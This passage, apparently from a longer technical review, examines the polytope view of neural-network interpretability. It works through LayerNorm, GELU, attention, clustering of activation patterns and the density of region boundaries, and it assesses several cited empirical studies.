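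If we read the three-neuron network's inputs as two features, each present (1) or absent (0), the third neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), is on only when both are present. The output adds the two features and subtracts twice this neuron's activation, so it is 1 when exactly one feature is present and 0 otherwise. This description uses two input directions, one new hidden feature and one output. It explains the threshold and is shorter than a table of seven regions.

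The simple account in terms of "both" and "exactly one" works only for inputs of 0 and 1. At (0.5, 0.5) the output is 1, which the account doesn't predict, so we have to calculate it using the threshold. The more often features occur at intermediate strengths, the weaker the case for the directions view.

Black and colleagues make a similar point about superposition. Even if we had a complete list of a layer's feature directions, each combination of features would produce its own pattern of interference, and for most combinations it would be hard to tell which neurons are above threshold without doing the arithmetic. In the pentagon from the superposition experiments, an absent feature whose two neighbours are both present still has a reading of 0.31 after the bias and ReLU. Whether such a reading matters depends on the next layer's thresholds. Black and colleagues grant that if interference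 were always negligible for realistic inputs, we could predict the network's behaviour without polytopes, so the dispute becomes an empirical one about the size of interference in trained networks.

In the same exchange, Sharkey stressed that a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes. If every boundary passed through the origin, each polytope would extend outward without limit, and polytopes would "essentially be directions". This is correct about scale, because such polytopes are cones, as in networks without biases, and multiplying a vector by a positive number keeps it in the same cone. But a cone contains many directions, and the network can treat the sum of two vectors quite differently from either vector.

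The network y = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) has no biases. The inputs (2, −1) and (−1, 2) lie in different cones, and each gives an output of 2. Their sum, (1, 1), lies in a third cone and also gives 2, whereas adding the two outputs would give 4. Features that keep their meaning under scaling may therefore still fail to add up, and researchers want to use directions largely so that they can add features together.

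### What layer normalisation removes

In most transformers, the overall length of a vector has much less influence than it does in InceptionV1. Before each block reads from the residual stream, GPT-2 and similar models apply layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which computes

LN(x) = (x − mean(x)) / √(var(x) + ε).

The mean and variance run over the coordinates of one vector, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A learned scale and shift follow, which one can merge into the next block's weights. Doubling x doubles the numerator and, apart from ε, the denominator, so the result doesn't change. In a stream of n dimensions, all normalised vectors have a length of nearly √n and differ only in direction.

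A commenter argued that LayerNorm poses a problem for treating polytopes as units of meaning. LayerNorm rescales a vector by a factor that depends on every feature in it at once, so a network could hardly control that factor. If rescaling could move a feature into a different polytope and change its meaning, training should strongly favour representations for which scale doesn't matter, which means directions. Sharkey called this reasonable and said the group hadn't thought much about LayerNorm. But Sharkey maintained that each layer is still nonlinear, and that it would be valuable to know whether the pressure towards directions is strong enough for researchers to ignore polytopes.

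For a single MLP block, the commenter's point holds exactly. Two residual stream vectors that point in the same direction become identical after normalisation, so they fall in the same polytope and produce the same output. Scaling the vector, as in the cougar experiment, would therefore have no effect on the block's output. But scaling strengthens every feature by the same factor, which seldom happens when one feature gets stronger.

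In this example, a stream has four dimensions and two feature directions, a = (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 and b = (0, 0, 1, −1)/√2. Both have length 1 and mean zero, and they are at right angles. One neuron in the next MLP block reads along a and another along b, each with a threshold of 1.4.

| Stream vector | After LayerNorm | Neuron for a | Neuron for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3a + 4b | 1.20a + 1.60b | off | on |
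| 6a + 8b | 1.20a + 1.60b | off | on |
| 6a + 4b | 1.66a + 1.11b | on | off |

Doubling both features changes nothing. Doubling only a switches on the neuron for a but also switches off the neuron for b, even though the amount of b in the stream hasn't changed. Normalisation keeps the vector's length constant, so a stronger feature takes up a larger share of it and leaves less for the others. A change in the relative strength of features can therefore move an input across a boundary when scaling them all equally can't.

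The table also suggests that a neuron's threshold is more naturally stated as an angle. After LayerNorm, each of these neurons is on when the vector points within about 46 degrees of the direction the neuron reads. Strengthening a turns the vector towards a, from 53 degrees away to 34, and away from b. In the stream before normalisation, the vectors that switch on such a neuron form a round cone (ignoring the mean, which LayerNorm subtracts), so the regions have flat sides only after normalisation. A region's affine map likewise applies only to the normalised vector, because the division in LayerNorm isn't affine.

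One feature can do only a limited amount in this way. As a grows while b stays the same, the normalised vector moves along an arc from near b towards a and settles there. A flat boundary can meet that arc at most twice, so each neuron in the block flips at most twice and the pattern then stays fixed. An experiment proposed on the forum would measure the effect on the MLP block's output by gradually turning a normalised vector from one direction to another and recording how smoothly the output changes. A smooth change would suggest that researchers can ignore the boundaries in between.

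Even the overall length of the stream vector matters once we look beyond one block. Suppose the vector is 4a and an MLP block adds 3b. After normalisation, the next block receives 1.60a + 1.20b. If we double the vector to 8a, the first block receives the same normalised input and again adds 3b, but LayerNorm turns the new total, 8a + 3b, into 1.87a + 0.70b. The first block's contribution is now smaller relative to what was already in the stream, so different neurons may well switch on in the next block. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues more broadly that, although each update adds to the stream, the stream is not linear with respect to anything of much use to researchers.

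A network could also preserve information about scale by keeping one very large component in the stream. If the vector is 3a + 4b + 100c, where c is at right angles to a and b, its length depends almost entirely on the c component. Doubling the a and b components then barely changes the divisor in LayerNorm, so their normalised strengths nearly double. Another commenter, replying to the one who had raised the LayerNorm problem, thought that some GPT-2 models have a direction like c. If they do, the pressure against scale-dependent meanings is weaker than the formula suggests.

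*Re-Examining LayerNorm*, a later post from Conjecture that thanks Black and Sharkey for comments, calls both features-as-directions and polytopes unhelpful, or even harmful, for understanding how LayerNorm affects a network's representations. One commenter on the post reports that an MLP with LayerNorm can learn to classify handwritten digits. Another quotes a comparison between calling LayerNorm "just doing normalization" and saying that ReLU merely makes numbers nonnegative. If LayerNorm itself performs computation, a list of active MLP neurons omits part of the mechanism.

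### Soft codes for smooth activation functions

GPT-2 also lacks sharp boundaries, because its MLP blocks use GELU instead of ReLU. ReLU multiplies a pre-activation z by 0 or 1, whereas GELU multiplies it by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This factor is 0.02 at z = −2, 0.5 at z = 0 and 0.98 at z = 2, so a neuron passes gradually from off to on.

Black and colleagues adopt a solution from a second 2018 paper by Balestriero and Baraniuk. It replaces the binary activation pattern with a soft code, whose entries are probabilities. An input then belongs to every region to some degree, and the map at that input is the average of all the regions' maps, weighted by each region's probability.

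If the three-neuron network uses GELU instead of ReLU, the pre-activations at (0.4, 0.4) are still 0.4, 0.4 and −0.2, but the code changes from 110 to the soft code (0.66, 0.66, 0.42). If we treat the entries as independent probabilities, pattern 110 gets a weight of only 25 per cent and 111 gets 18 per cent. Even 001, which no input to the ReLU network can produce, gets 5 per cent. The weighted average of the eight patterns' maps gives an output of 0.69, which is exactly what the GELU network computes. The ReLU network's output is 0.8. Farther out, at (4, 4), nearly all the weight falls on 111 and the soft code is practically binary.

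The averaged map gives the right output at its own input, but it doesn't show how the output responds to small changes, because changing the input also changes the weights. For a neuron at 0.4, the soft entry is 0.66, while the output rises 0.80 times as fast as the pre-activation. The second premise, that a whole region shares one map, therefore holds only approximately and only where most neurons are well away from zero. Near the thresholds, every input has its own map. Hamming distance also has to be replaced, for example by the sum of the differences between soft entries. In their GPT-2 tests, Black and colleagues still turned the codes into binary vectors, which treats a neuron at 0.01 as fully on and one at −0.01 as fully off.

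Gated functions such as SwiGLU cause a different problem. Each hidden unit computes two weighted sums of the same input, passes the first through a smooth threshold called Swish, and multiplies the result by the second. When the first sum is large and positive, Swish leaves it almost unchanged, so the unit's output is close to the product of the two sums, which is generally quadratic in the input. The regions may still have recognisable boundaries, but the map inside them isn't affine even far from any threshold, and a soft code doesn't make it affine.

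### Attention

Attention is the hardest problem for the proposal, and Black and colleagues left it unresolved. An attention head takes a weighted average of vectors that it reads from different token positions. It calculates the weights from scores, each of which is the dot product of a vector from the current position and a vector from the position being read. If the weights were constant, the head's output would be a linear function of the vectors it reads. But the weights change continuously with the input, so a finite list of patterns can't describe them the way on/off patterns describe ReLU neurons.

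Suppose an attention head reads the value 1 from an earlier token and 0 from the current one. If the two attention scores are equal, each token gets a weight of 0.5 and the head outputs 0.5. If the earlier token's score is higher by 2, its weight and the head's output both rise to 0.88. A later neuron that turns on when this output exceeds 0.7 is off in the first case and on in the second, so the polytope changes, even though the vector at the current position and the value read from the earlier token can be the same in both cases.

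A pattern that spans several transformer layers therefore corresponds to a region in the joint space of all the token positions. A sentence with one more word has a larger space, which divides into regions differently. If attention always picked the single token with the highest score, the joint space would again divide into regions, each with a fixed linear map from the vectors to the head's output. The boundaries would lie where two scores tie. Since scores are products, these boundaries would be curved in the joint space, but flat for any fixed vector at the current position. Real attention also blurs them, as GELU blurs those of ReLU.

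In their GPT-2 tests, Black and colleagues avoid the problem by treating each token as a separate data point and recording only MLP neurons. Two tokens can have the same MLP activation pattern across several layers while attention mixes in different amounts of the surrounding text, so the same pattern doesn't guarantee that the network applies the same map to both tokens.

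## Whether similar activation patterns mean similar things

The case for polytope groups rests on the premise that similar vectors which a network transforms in similar ways probably mean similar things. An easy way to test a version of this premise is to record the activation patterns of many labelled inputs, find the patterns closest to a new input's by Hamming distance, and check whether the inputs that produced them share the new input's label. Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2014) ran this test on image classifiers in *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*, eight years before the polytope proposal. They used the term "subnetwork" for the set of neurons that an input turns on, and hypothesized that similar subnetworks respond to similar inputs.

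### Classifying images by pattern alone

They used the nearest-neighbour method, which gives a new image the most common label among the k training images with the closest patterns. The patterns covered only the last hidden layer. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, this method misclassified 158 of the 10,000 test images using patterns from a ReLU network, while the network's own output misclassified 161. Chance could easily shift such counts by ten, so the two performed about equally well, even though a pattern leaves out how strongly each neuron is active.

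For harder images they used maxout networks, which divide neurons into small groups and pass on only the largest pre-activation in each group. The pattern has a 1 for the neuron with the largest pre-activation in each group and a 0 for the others. The network computes a single affine map for all inputs that share a pattern, so these patterns label polytopes too, but the boundaries lie where two neurons in a group tie for the largest pre-activation, not where one neuron's pre-activation crosses zero. The table gives error rates on MNIST and on two sets of small colour photographs, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred).

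| Network and images | Network's own output | Neighbours by values passed on | Neighbours by values before the competition | Neighbours by pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, MNIST | 1.61% | – | – | 1.58% |
| Maxout, MNIST | 1.16% | – | 1.21% | 1.31% |
| Maxout, CIFAR-10 | 9.94% | 9.63% | 10.11% | 11.36% |
| Maxout, CIFAR-100 | 34.49% | 37.54% | 41.37% | 43.63% |

Raw activations do better than the patterns in every row that allows the comparison. On CIFAR-100, the patterns do six points worse than the values passed to the next layer, a difference of about 600 of the 10,000 test images. Binarising causes only part of this gap. The next layer receives the winning value but no record of which neuron won, so a distance that counts winners includes differences that don't affect the output. The values before the competition also show which neuron won, and the patterns do worse than these by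 1.25 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.26 on CIFAR-100. Srivastava and colleagues reported no comparison with raw activations for the ReLU network, which is closest to the polytope proposal.

Class labels are also an easy test of meaning. Ten equally common labels carry about 3.3 bits of information, whereas a pattern over 1,000 neurons can carry up to 1,000 bits. One would also most expect the class to dominate in the penultimate layer, because the output layer scores each class by a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so training the network to classify pushes the classes apart there. Two patterns may be close because both images show cats, even if the images have nothing else in common.

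ImageNet is harder, with over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Srivastava and colleagues took patterns over 4,096 neurons from two existing networks and counted an error when the right class was missing from the best five guesses. Patterns from the first network gave an error of 29.2 per cent, against 19.2 for the network itself. Patterns from the second, more accurate network gave 20.4 per cent, against 13.5. They also used the patterns to search for images, ranking stored images by Hamming distance from a query image. The patterns scored 58.3 for the first five results, where 100 means that all five have the right class. DiffHash, a method that learns binary codes from the network's activations and from pairs of images labelled as similar or dissimilar, scored 61.0. The patterns needed no extra training, and those for the whole training set fit in about half a gigabyte. This makes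 a good case for using them to store and find images, which requires only that most near neighbours belong to the right class.

### What training contributes

Srivastava and colleagues tested whether activation patterns merely copy similarities already present in the pixels. They plotted the patterns of all 10,000 MNIST test images with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points on a page so that close neighbours stay close. In a trained ReLU network with three hidden layers, the patterns from the penultimate layer formed ten clear clusters, one for each digit. Some 4s that the network had confused with 9s lay among the 9s. The same layer of an untrained network showed no structure, so the clusters in the trained network come from learning.

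The first hidden layer of an untrained network did show some structure, because even random weights preserve information about the angle between inputs. If the weights into each neuron point in a random direction and there are no biases, the neuron's boundary passes through the origin, and the chance that it separates two inputs is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. Two inputs 60 degrees apart will therefore differ in about a third of the neurons. With 1,000 neurons, the number that differ (the Hamming distance) will usually be within 30 of 333, which gives the angle to within about five degrees.

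Even in a random layer, the Hamming distance between two activation patterns measures how close the inputs are, so similar patterns for similar inputs need not reflect anything the neurons have learned.

Srivastava and colleagues also followed the patterns during training. After each pass through the MNIST training set, they measured the share of images for which each neuron had switched on or off since the previous pass. Averaged over neurons, this share started at 20 per cent and fell below 5 per cent after about three passes. They interpreted this as a short phase in which the network assigns images to subnetworks, followed by a long one in which it adjusts those subnetworks.

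Recent results from much larger networks support the same conclusion. In *Regime Change Hypothesis*, Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026) compared changes in activation patterns with changes in weights for 18 combinations of model and dataset, including transformers with ReLU in their MLP blocks. They recorded both kinds of change after every training batch, rescaled the two curves to a common range and averaged each over the training run. The average was lower for patterns in 17 of the 18 cases. The ratio of the weight average to the pattern average had a mean of 3.85 but varied widely, from 1.05 for one small MLP to 12 for a version of GPT-2. The exception, an MLP trained on MNIST, had a ratio of 0.71.

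Pérez-Corral and colleagues caution that the ratio compares relative amounts of change and doesn't directly measure when either quantity settles. A ratio above 1 is also unsurprising, because a neuron whose pre-activation is far from zero stays on or off while the weights keep changing, so its entry in the pattern can settle long before its weights do. The experiment found that patterns change little late in training, which helps anyone who wants to catalogue them, but it didn't test whether the patterns mean anything.

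### One pattern per image

Patterns over the whole network divide inputs much more finely than patterns from one late layer. In *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, He, Lei and colleagues (2021) recorded patterns over all the ReLU layers of networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that almost every training image had its own pattern. This is a problem for interpretation because a single polytope rarely groups images together, so any shared meaning has to show up in the distances between patterns.

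An untrained MLP also gave nearly every MNIST image its own activation pattern, so unique patterns are not evidence of learning. But simple classifiers sorted the untrained network's patterns into digits poorly. However, when He and colleagues fed trained networks random points from the unit ball, the number of regions the points occupied was less than a fifth of the number of points. They suggest that training shrinks the regions around real data and leaves regions far from the data mostly unchanged.

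The comparison may exaggerate the effect. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an MNIST image is a vector with a typical length of about 9, while a point in the unit ball has length at most 1. The random points are therefore much closer together than the digits, and that alone could put many of them in the same region.

He and colleagues tested whether nearby activation patterns share a class by applying nearest neighbours and K-means to the patterns of five convolutional networks trained on MNIST. K-means divides the patterns into a chosen number of clusters around central points without using labels. The researchers chose ten clusters and labelled them afterwards to give the highest accuracy.

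| Network | Nearest-neighbour accuracy | K-means accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-18 | 99.33% | 99.95% |
| ResNet-34 | 99.49% | 99.66% |
| ResNet-18 | 99.32% | 98.96% |
| ResNeXt-26 | 99.24% | 98.31% |
| DenseNet-28 | 98.59% | 69.87% |

In four of the networks, the digits form ten compact groups that an algorithm can find without labels. K-means does worse on DenseNet-28, even though the network's nearest-neighbour accuracy shows that the closest patterns nearly always belong to the same digit. A likely explanation is that some digits occupy several separate groups. If the images of one digit form two distant groups and K-means assigns a cluster to each, two other digits have to share a cluster. Black and colleagues expect this kind of scattering in early layers, and it makes a list of groups longer.

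He and colleagues also compared layers in an MLP with five hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10. In the first layer, almost every image had its own pattern, and classifying images by their patterns worked poorly. In later layers, more images shared a pattern and classification improved. Using only the last layer's patterns worked about as well as combining the patterns of all five layers. So similar patterns indicate similar classes mainly in late layers, and they do so more reliably as the network brings images of the same class together.

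### Differences that the labels leave out

A better test would look for distinctions that the network was not trained to report. In *Explaining Predictions of Deep Neural Classifier via Activation Analysis*, Stano, Benesova and Marták (2020) built such a test from brain scans. They added an artificial texture to certain brain areas in scans of 361 people with normal cognition, then trained a network to tell two classes of textured scans apart. Each class contained two subgroups, or four in a second version, with textures in different places, but the training labels gave only the class.

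For each test scan, they retrieved the scans of the same class with the closest binary codes and checked whether these belonged to the same subgroup. The nearest scan counted for half of the score, the next for a quarter, and so on, so a perfect score is close to 1. Random retrieval would score about 0.5 with two equal subgroups or 0.25 with four. With two subgroups, the average scores were between 0.87 and 0.94 in all three layers they tested. With four, the two classes averaged 0.42 and 0.48 in an early layer and 0.69 and 0.71 in the deepest one.

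Similar codes can therefore reflect more than the class label. However, these codes retain some information about activation strength, unlike plain on/off patterns. Stano and colleagues fitted two bell curves to each neuron's range of activations and recorded which curve, if either, a new activation fell under. They did not compare the codes with raw activations, and a patch of stripes or chessboard squares is a more obvious difference than most that researchers care about. Subgroups did separate more clearly when heat maps showed that the network was relying on the textured area, as one would expect if the codes reflect distinctions that the network uses.

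### Clusters without labels

Language models usually have no list of classes to check clusters against, so Black and colleagues searched for clusters and then read their members to see what they had in common. They did this to test the first prediction, that a polysemantic direction overlaps with several regions that each have one meaning. They used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points without needing the number of groups in advance and can leave isolated points unclustered.

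"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" first clustered activations. For InceptionV1, it used the vector of all channels at one position in the image. For GPT-2 small, it used all 3,072 neurons of an MLP layer at six tokens picked from each sequence of 1,024, as Sharkey explained on the forum. Some clusters contained particular kinds of animal, and some in the later layers of GPT-2 contained strings of DNA letters or words for particular emotional states.

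Clustering binary patterns by Hamming distance again produced recognisable groups. In early layers of GPT-2, one cluster contained "http" and "https". In later layers, another contained different words for groups of patients in medical trials. Patterns that spanned several layers up to the last formed clusters for references to figures and tables, decimal points in numbers, and spans of time, such as "three years later" and "months ago".

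The decimal points are weaker evidence than the spans of time. All decimal points are the same character, so part of their similarity may come directly from the token, although the model still has to separate them from full stops. The spans of time include different words and come from very different kinds of text, from a history of the Kurds to an interview about rifle parts. The labels can also be uncertain. The caption for a fourth cluster describes it as words followed by commas, but lists conjunctive pronouns as another possible common property.

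Black and colleagues report that most of the activation clusters in both networks had one meaning, but give no percentage. They also give no rate for the pattern clusters and don't say how many tokens fell outside all clusters. They judged meaning by looking at examples, apparently without independent raters or a fixed scoring rule. This experiment also lacked the untrained control that Srivastava and colleagues had used. Readers can see that clusters with one meaning exist, but can't tell how common they are or whether patterns produce more of them than activations do.

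Black and colleagues were mildly surprised that the clusters stay readable after binarising. The calculation for a random layer makes this less surprising, because it shows that a few thousand on/off values can record the angle between two vectors quite precisely.

### Directions under the same test

Black and colleagues also tested directions, using non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to find 64 of them in layer 4 of GPT-2 small. NMF approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of shared directions, with no negative numbers in the directions or the weights. They measured the cosine similarity between each direction and every activation vector, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Then they looked at which pattern clusters the most similar vectors came from.

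The NMF directions appeared to be largely monosemantic, both here and in InceptionV1, while single neurons still looked highly polysemantic. A strong version of the polytope view would predict that even these directions change meaning as they cross many boundaries. Black and colleagues concluded that some directions stay coherent across all the polytopes of a layer. The 64 directions therefore also did well on the test they had applied to clusters.

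The result is weaker evidence for directions than it looks, because the plots show only the vectors most similar to each direction. A direction could have a clear meaning among these vectors but not among the rest. The original objection to directions was that their meaning can change with a vector's length, and the test can't detect this because cosine similarity ignores length.

Using the clusters as evidence for the first prediction poses a more basic difficulty. The commenter who raised the LayerNorm problem asked whether the clustering used whole vectors or projections onto one direction, then distinguished two claims that are easy to confuse.

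- Inputs with similar meanings have similar full activation vectors. The commenter found this fairly intuitive.
- If one takes a single polysemantic direction, keeps only each input's projection onto it, and clusters those numbers, each cluster has a clear meaning. This would be surprising, and strong evidence for the polytope view.

The clustering experiments support the first claim. Neuron 233 of InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles, but photographs of dogs and lamp posts also differ in the activations of hundreds of other neurons, so a clustering algorithm given the whole activation vector can separate them easily. Someone who thinks features are directions would expect the same result, because the two photographs activate different features. To support the second claim, the neuron's own activation would have to separate them. For example, dog noses might produce activations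 between 1 and 2 and poles between 3 and 4, with thresholds of later neurons in the gap.

The second claim is stronger than Black and colleagues need for their prediction. Two vectors can have the same projection onto a direction and still lie in different polytopes, so a region may have one meaning even if a single number can't identify it. But both views imply the weaker prediction, and the paper reports no experiment on the stronger claim.

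### On/off patterns in GPT-2 since then

In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) ran a more quantitative test on a language model. Balogh ran 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through GPT-2 small and fitted one affine map to the whole last MLP layer. The gap between the layer's real output and the map's output measures how much nonlinear processing a token receives. Balogh counted a neuron as on if its output exceeded 0.1, then chose the eight neurons that differed most in how often they were on between tokens with very little nonlinear processing and tokens with somewhat more. The on/off patterns Balogh recorded cover only these eight neurons.

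Some of the patterns correspond to grammar. The pattern with only neuron 2821 on was 41 times as common in the second group of tokens as in the first, and its tokens were mostly function words such as "a", "and" and "is". When neuron 2600 was also on, the tokens were mainly subject pronouns such as "he", "she" and "it". When neuron 1829 was on instead of 2600, they were words from past-tense narrative, such as "was" and "his". These categories overlap, since "the" and "and" appear under both the first and third patterns, and "had" under both the first and second. Even so, patterns over eight neurons are short enough to read, unlike the codes of about 12,000 digits that Black and colleagues clustered across four layers.

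Balogh also compared binary and continuous values of the same eight neurons, which most of the earlier work did not do. The first task was to predict whether a token was among the quarter with the most nonlinear processing. Binary values were accurate 79.2 per cent of the time and continuous values 78.8 per cent, from which Balogh concludes that binarising loses essentially nothing for this decision. But always answering "no" would be right 75 per cent of the time, so the continuous values carried little information that binarising could lose. The continuous values were clearly better at predicting the size of the layer's output, explaining 36 per cent of the variation against 22 per cent for the binary ones. Both tasks test whether a pattern predicts what the layer will do, so they bear only indirectly on meaning.

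A second set of neurons gave a sharper result. Seven neurons in the layer, including neuron 2600, are on for most tokens. Neuron 2123 is on for only 0.5 per cent of tokens when all seven are on, and for 94.7 per cent when none are. In an untrained copy of the model, it was on for about 78 per cent of tokens regardless of how many of the seven were on, so this relationship comes from training. The layer also matters more when the seven are off. Removing its output raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, by 43.3 per cent for tokens with none of the seven on and by 10.1 per cent for tokens with all seven on. Switching off neuron 2123 alone made no measurable difference, so its state indicates what the layer is doing but does not control it.

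Balogh did not find the same clean arrangement in GPT-2 Medium or GPT-2 Large. One explanation Balogh considers is that a layer with only 3,072 neurons may have too few for smoother solutions and so have to switch sharply. If so, readable on/off patterns would become rarer as models grow.

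## Whether polytope boundaries fall where meaning changes

In late layers, inputs of the same class tend to have similar activation patterns. Black and colleagues predicted more specifically that a trained network has more boundaries between inputs that differ in meaning than between inputs that don't. They expected boundaries to cluster between features because thresholds suppress interference, and between classes because folding separates the classes.

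Counting boundaries alone would be misleading, because inputs from different classes usually lie farther apart and a longer path crosses more boundaries wherever they are. Black and colleagues therefore use boundary density, the Hamming distance between two points' activation patterns divided by the Euclidean distance between the points. In the three-neuron network, the points (0.4, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.6) have the patterns 110 and 111. The patterns differ in one position and the points are about 0.28 apart, so the density is about 3.5 boundaries per unit of distance.

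### Neurons that flip twice

The Hamming distance between the activation patterns at two points can undercount the boundaries between them. Suppose we add the second-layer neuron h₄ to the example and move in a straight line from (0.2, 0.2) to (0.8, 0.8). h₄ switches on at (0.25, 0.25), h₃ switches on at (0.5, 0.5), and h₄ switches off at (0.75, 0.75). The line crosses three boundaries, but the patterns at its ends, 1100 and 1110, differ only in h₃. This can't happen with one hidden layer, because each neuron's boundary is then a single hyperplane, which a straight line crosses at most once.

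Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks*, call this effect space folding and measure it along a path. They divide the largest Hamming distance from the starting pattern by the total number of flips along the path, then subtract the result from 1. The walk above reaches a maximum distance of 2 and has three flips, so it scores 1/3. A path on which no neuron flips back scores 0.

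In networks trained on MNIST with two layers of 30 neurons, about 35 per cent of paths between different digits showed some folding. With two layers of 300 neurons, 97 per cent did, although the amount of folding per path changed little. The endpoint method therefore undercounts boundaries on nearly every such path in larger networks. Folding also gives distant inputs similar patterns, which would be useful if those inputs had the same meaning. But Lewandowski and colleagues saw similar behaviour for pairs of the same digit and pairs of different digits, so their results don't show that networks specifically fold together inputs with the same meaning.

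### Pairs from the same class and from different classes

Black and colleagues used the endpoint method on InceptionV1. They divided the density for each pair of images by the average over all pairs, then compared pairs from the same class with pairs from different classes. As predicted, the density was lower within a class than between classes in the trained network, but not in an untrained one. Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that the groups have the same spread, gave t = −14.7 and p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶.

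The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the true averages were equal. Here it is so small that chance is a very poor explanation of the gap, but it doesn't measure how large the gap is. The t statistic is the gap divided by its standard error, which shrinks as the number of pairs grows. With a hundred times as many pairs, a gap of the same size would give a t about ten times as large, so even a trivial difference can have a tiny p-value.

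We can estimate the effect size from the test, which had about 1,873 degrees of freedom. If the two groups have similar spreads, their means differ by between a third and two thirds of a standard deviation, depending on how the pairs were split between the groups. If the distributions are also bell-shaped, a random pair from different classes has a higher density than a random pair from the same class 60 to 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

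Black and colleagues call the difference small and note that the vertical axis of their chart starts at 80 per cent. On such an axis, a bar at 105 looks two thirds taller than a bar at 95, although its value is only about a tenth higher.

Dividing by distance also doesn't fully remove the effect of distance. In a random layer without biases, widening the angle between two input vectors of equal length from 60 to 90 degrees raises the share of neurons that separate them by 50 per cent, from a third to a half, but raises the straight-line distance between them by only 41 per cent. Boundary density therefore rises by 6 per cent, even though the boundaries have nothing to do with meaning.

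Training pushes classes apart, so simple geometry could account for part of the difference. Comparison with an untrained network doesn't rule this out, because training hasn't pushed that network's classes apart. Double flips probably reduce the difference, since longer paths leave more room for them. A fairer test would compare pairs of vectors that are the same distance and angle apart.

The difference between the two kinds of pair grows towards the output. Black and colleagues attribute this to early layers representing details that reveal little about the class. Two photographs of dogs may consist of very different lines and curves, but both contain fur, a dog's face and a tail, which later layers represent. However, classes also become more separated in later layers, which would produce the same trend, so the trend doesn't help decide between the two explanations.

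The endpoints of a path also don't show where along it the boundaries lie. To find out, Black and colleagues gradually turned one image's activation vector into another's and estimated the density from 150 random points around each step. In inception3a, an early layer, density was highest in the middle of the path, where the predicted class changed several times. They call this trend relatively weak and the evidence tentative.

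Their averages over 200 interpolations weaken it further. In early layers, density rose around the midpoint. They attribute this to the path leaving the range of typical activations, which could happen whether or not the classes differ. In later layers, density fell and the curve flattened. If boundaries gathered between classes, one would expect the clearest peak in those layers, where the two kinds of pair differ most.

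### The shell around the origin

The third prediction was that a scaled vector should change class mainly where it crosses many boundaries.

When Black and colleagues scaled activation vectors in inception3a, the density of polytope boundaries peaked about halfway between the original vector and the origin. They found this peak in every direction they tried, including random ones, and described it as a shell of densely packed boundaries around the origin. Boundaries became sparser as they scaled a vector up, yet the predicted class often changed far from the origin.

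In the three-neuron network, the predicted class can change away from a polytope boundary. Suppose the network assigns class A when its output y is positive and class B when y is negative. If we scale up the vector (0.4, 0.4), it crosses a boundary at (0.5, 0.5), where y is 1 and the class remains A. The class changes to B just beyond (1, 1), well inside region 111, without any neuron switching on or off. Within a region, each class score changes at a constant rate as we scale up the vector, so one score can overtake another without the vector crossing a boundary.

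Black and colleagues conclude that boundaries seem to mark only an inner limit, which is how far one can shrink a vector before its direction stops being valid. But in their motivating example, the class changed from cougar to cheetah when they scaled the vector up, so explaining it requires an outer limit. The affine maps determine where the class changes, and one can calculate that point from the class scores, but not from the density of boundaries.

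Even the inner limit is doubtful, because a random noise direction passes through the same kind of shell despite having no obvious meaning to lose. Black and colleagues suspect that the shell is related to how most of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies near its surface.

The shell was absent in untrained networks, but this may show only that training had not yet given them sizeable constants, not that the shell reflects something learned. Constants often start at or near zero, and without them, scaling a vector never moves it across a boundary.

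### Where boundaries go during training

A study by He and colleagues measured how training changes the diameters of the regions around real data. For each region, they picked a random direction and found the longest line segment in that direction that fit inside the region. In a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons, the diameters for MNIST images were more tightly concentrated after 500 passes through the training data than after ten. They were also smaller for MNIST images than for random points. The researchers took both results as support for their suggestion that training shrinks mainly the regions near real data.

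Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, found that the regions can grow again. Their measure, local complexity, is the number of boundaries close to one input. In most experiments, they place 50 points 0.005 from the input, in opposite pairs along 25 perpendicular directions. They then pass the points through the network and count the neurons that are on for some and off for others.

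Local complexity usually fell at first, then rose around the data until the network fitted its training examples, and finally fell again. In a four-layer MLP trained on 1,000 MNIST images, the final fall began after about 10,000 of 100,000 training steps.

Humayun and colleagues drew the exact regions in a flat slice through three training images. The boundaries had moved away from the images and crowded along the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes from one digit to another. They call this region migration. It coincided with better resistance to images altered slightly to fool the network. In some experiments, it also coincided with grokking, in which a network starts to do well on new inputs long after it has fitted its training data.

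This is the most direct evidence that boundaries in trained networks fall where meaning changes, at least if "meaning" means the network's final answer. It is weaker evidence about features. A photograph classifier may represent fur, grass and metal, but a concentration of boundaries between "dog" and "lamp post" doesn't show whether there are also boundaries between fur and grass. Local complexity followed a similar course in a transformer trained on modular addition and in a small GPT model trained to predict the next character of Shakespeare. But for these models, the measurements show boundaries moving away from the data, not towards the borders between concepts.

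*A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) gives a similar account, in which complexity first gathers near the training samples and later moves away. He and colleagues didn't see the second phase, but stopping too early doesn't seem to be the reason. With their batches of 128 images, 500 passes through the full MNIST training set take about 234,000 steps, more than twice as many as in the MNIST run by Humayun and colleagues. The two experiments also differ in depth, training set and measure, and any of these might explain the disagreement.

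Batch normalisation weakens the migration. It recentres and rescales each neuron's pre-activations using their average and spread over a batch of inputs. Recentring puts a neuron's threshold near the middle of the values it receives, so its boundary stays close to the data. When Humayun and colleagues added batch normalisation to an image classifier, fewer boundaries moved away. In a ResNet-18 trained on the full ImageNet set, local complexity kept rising, with no sign of migration.

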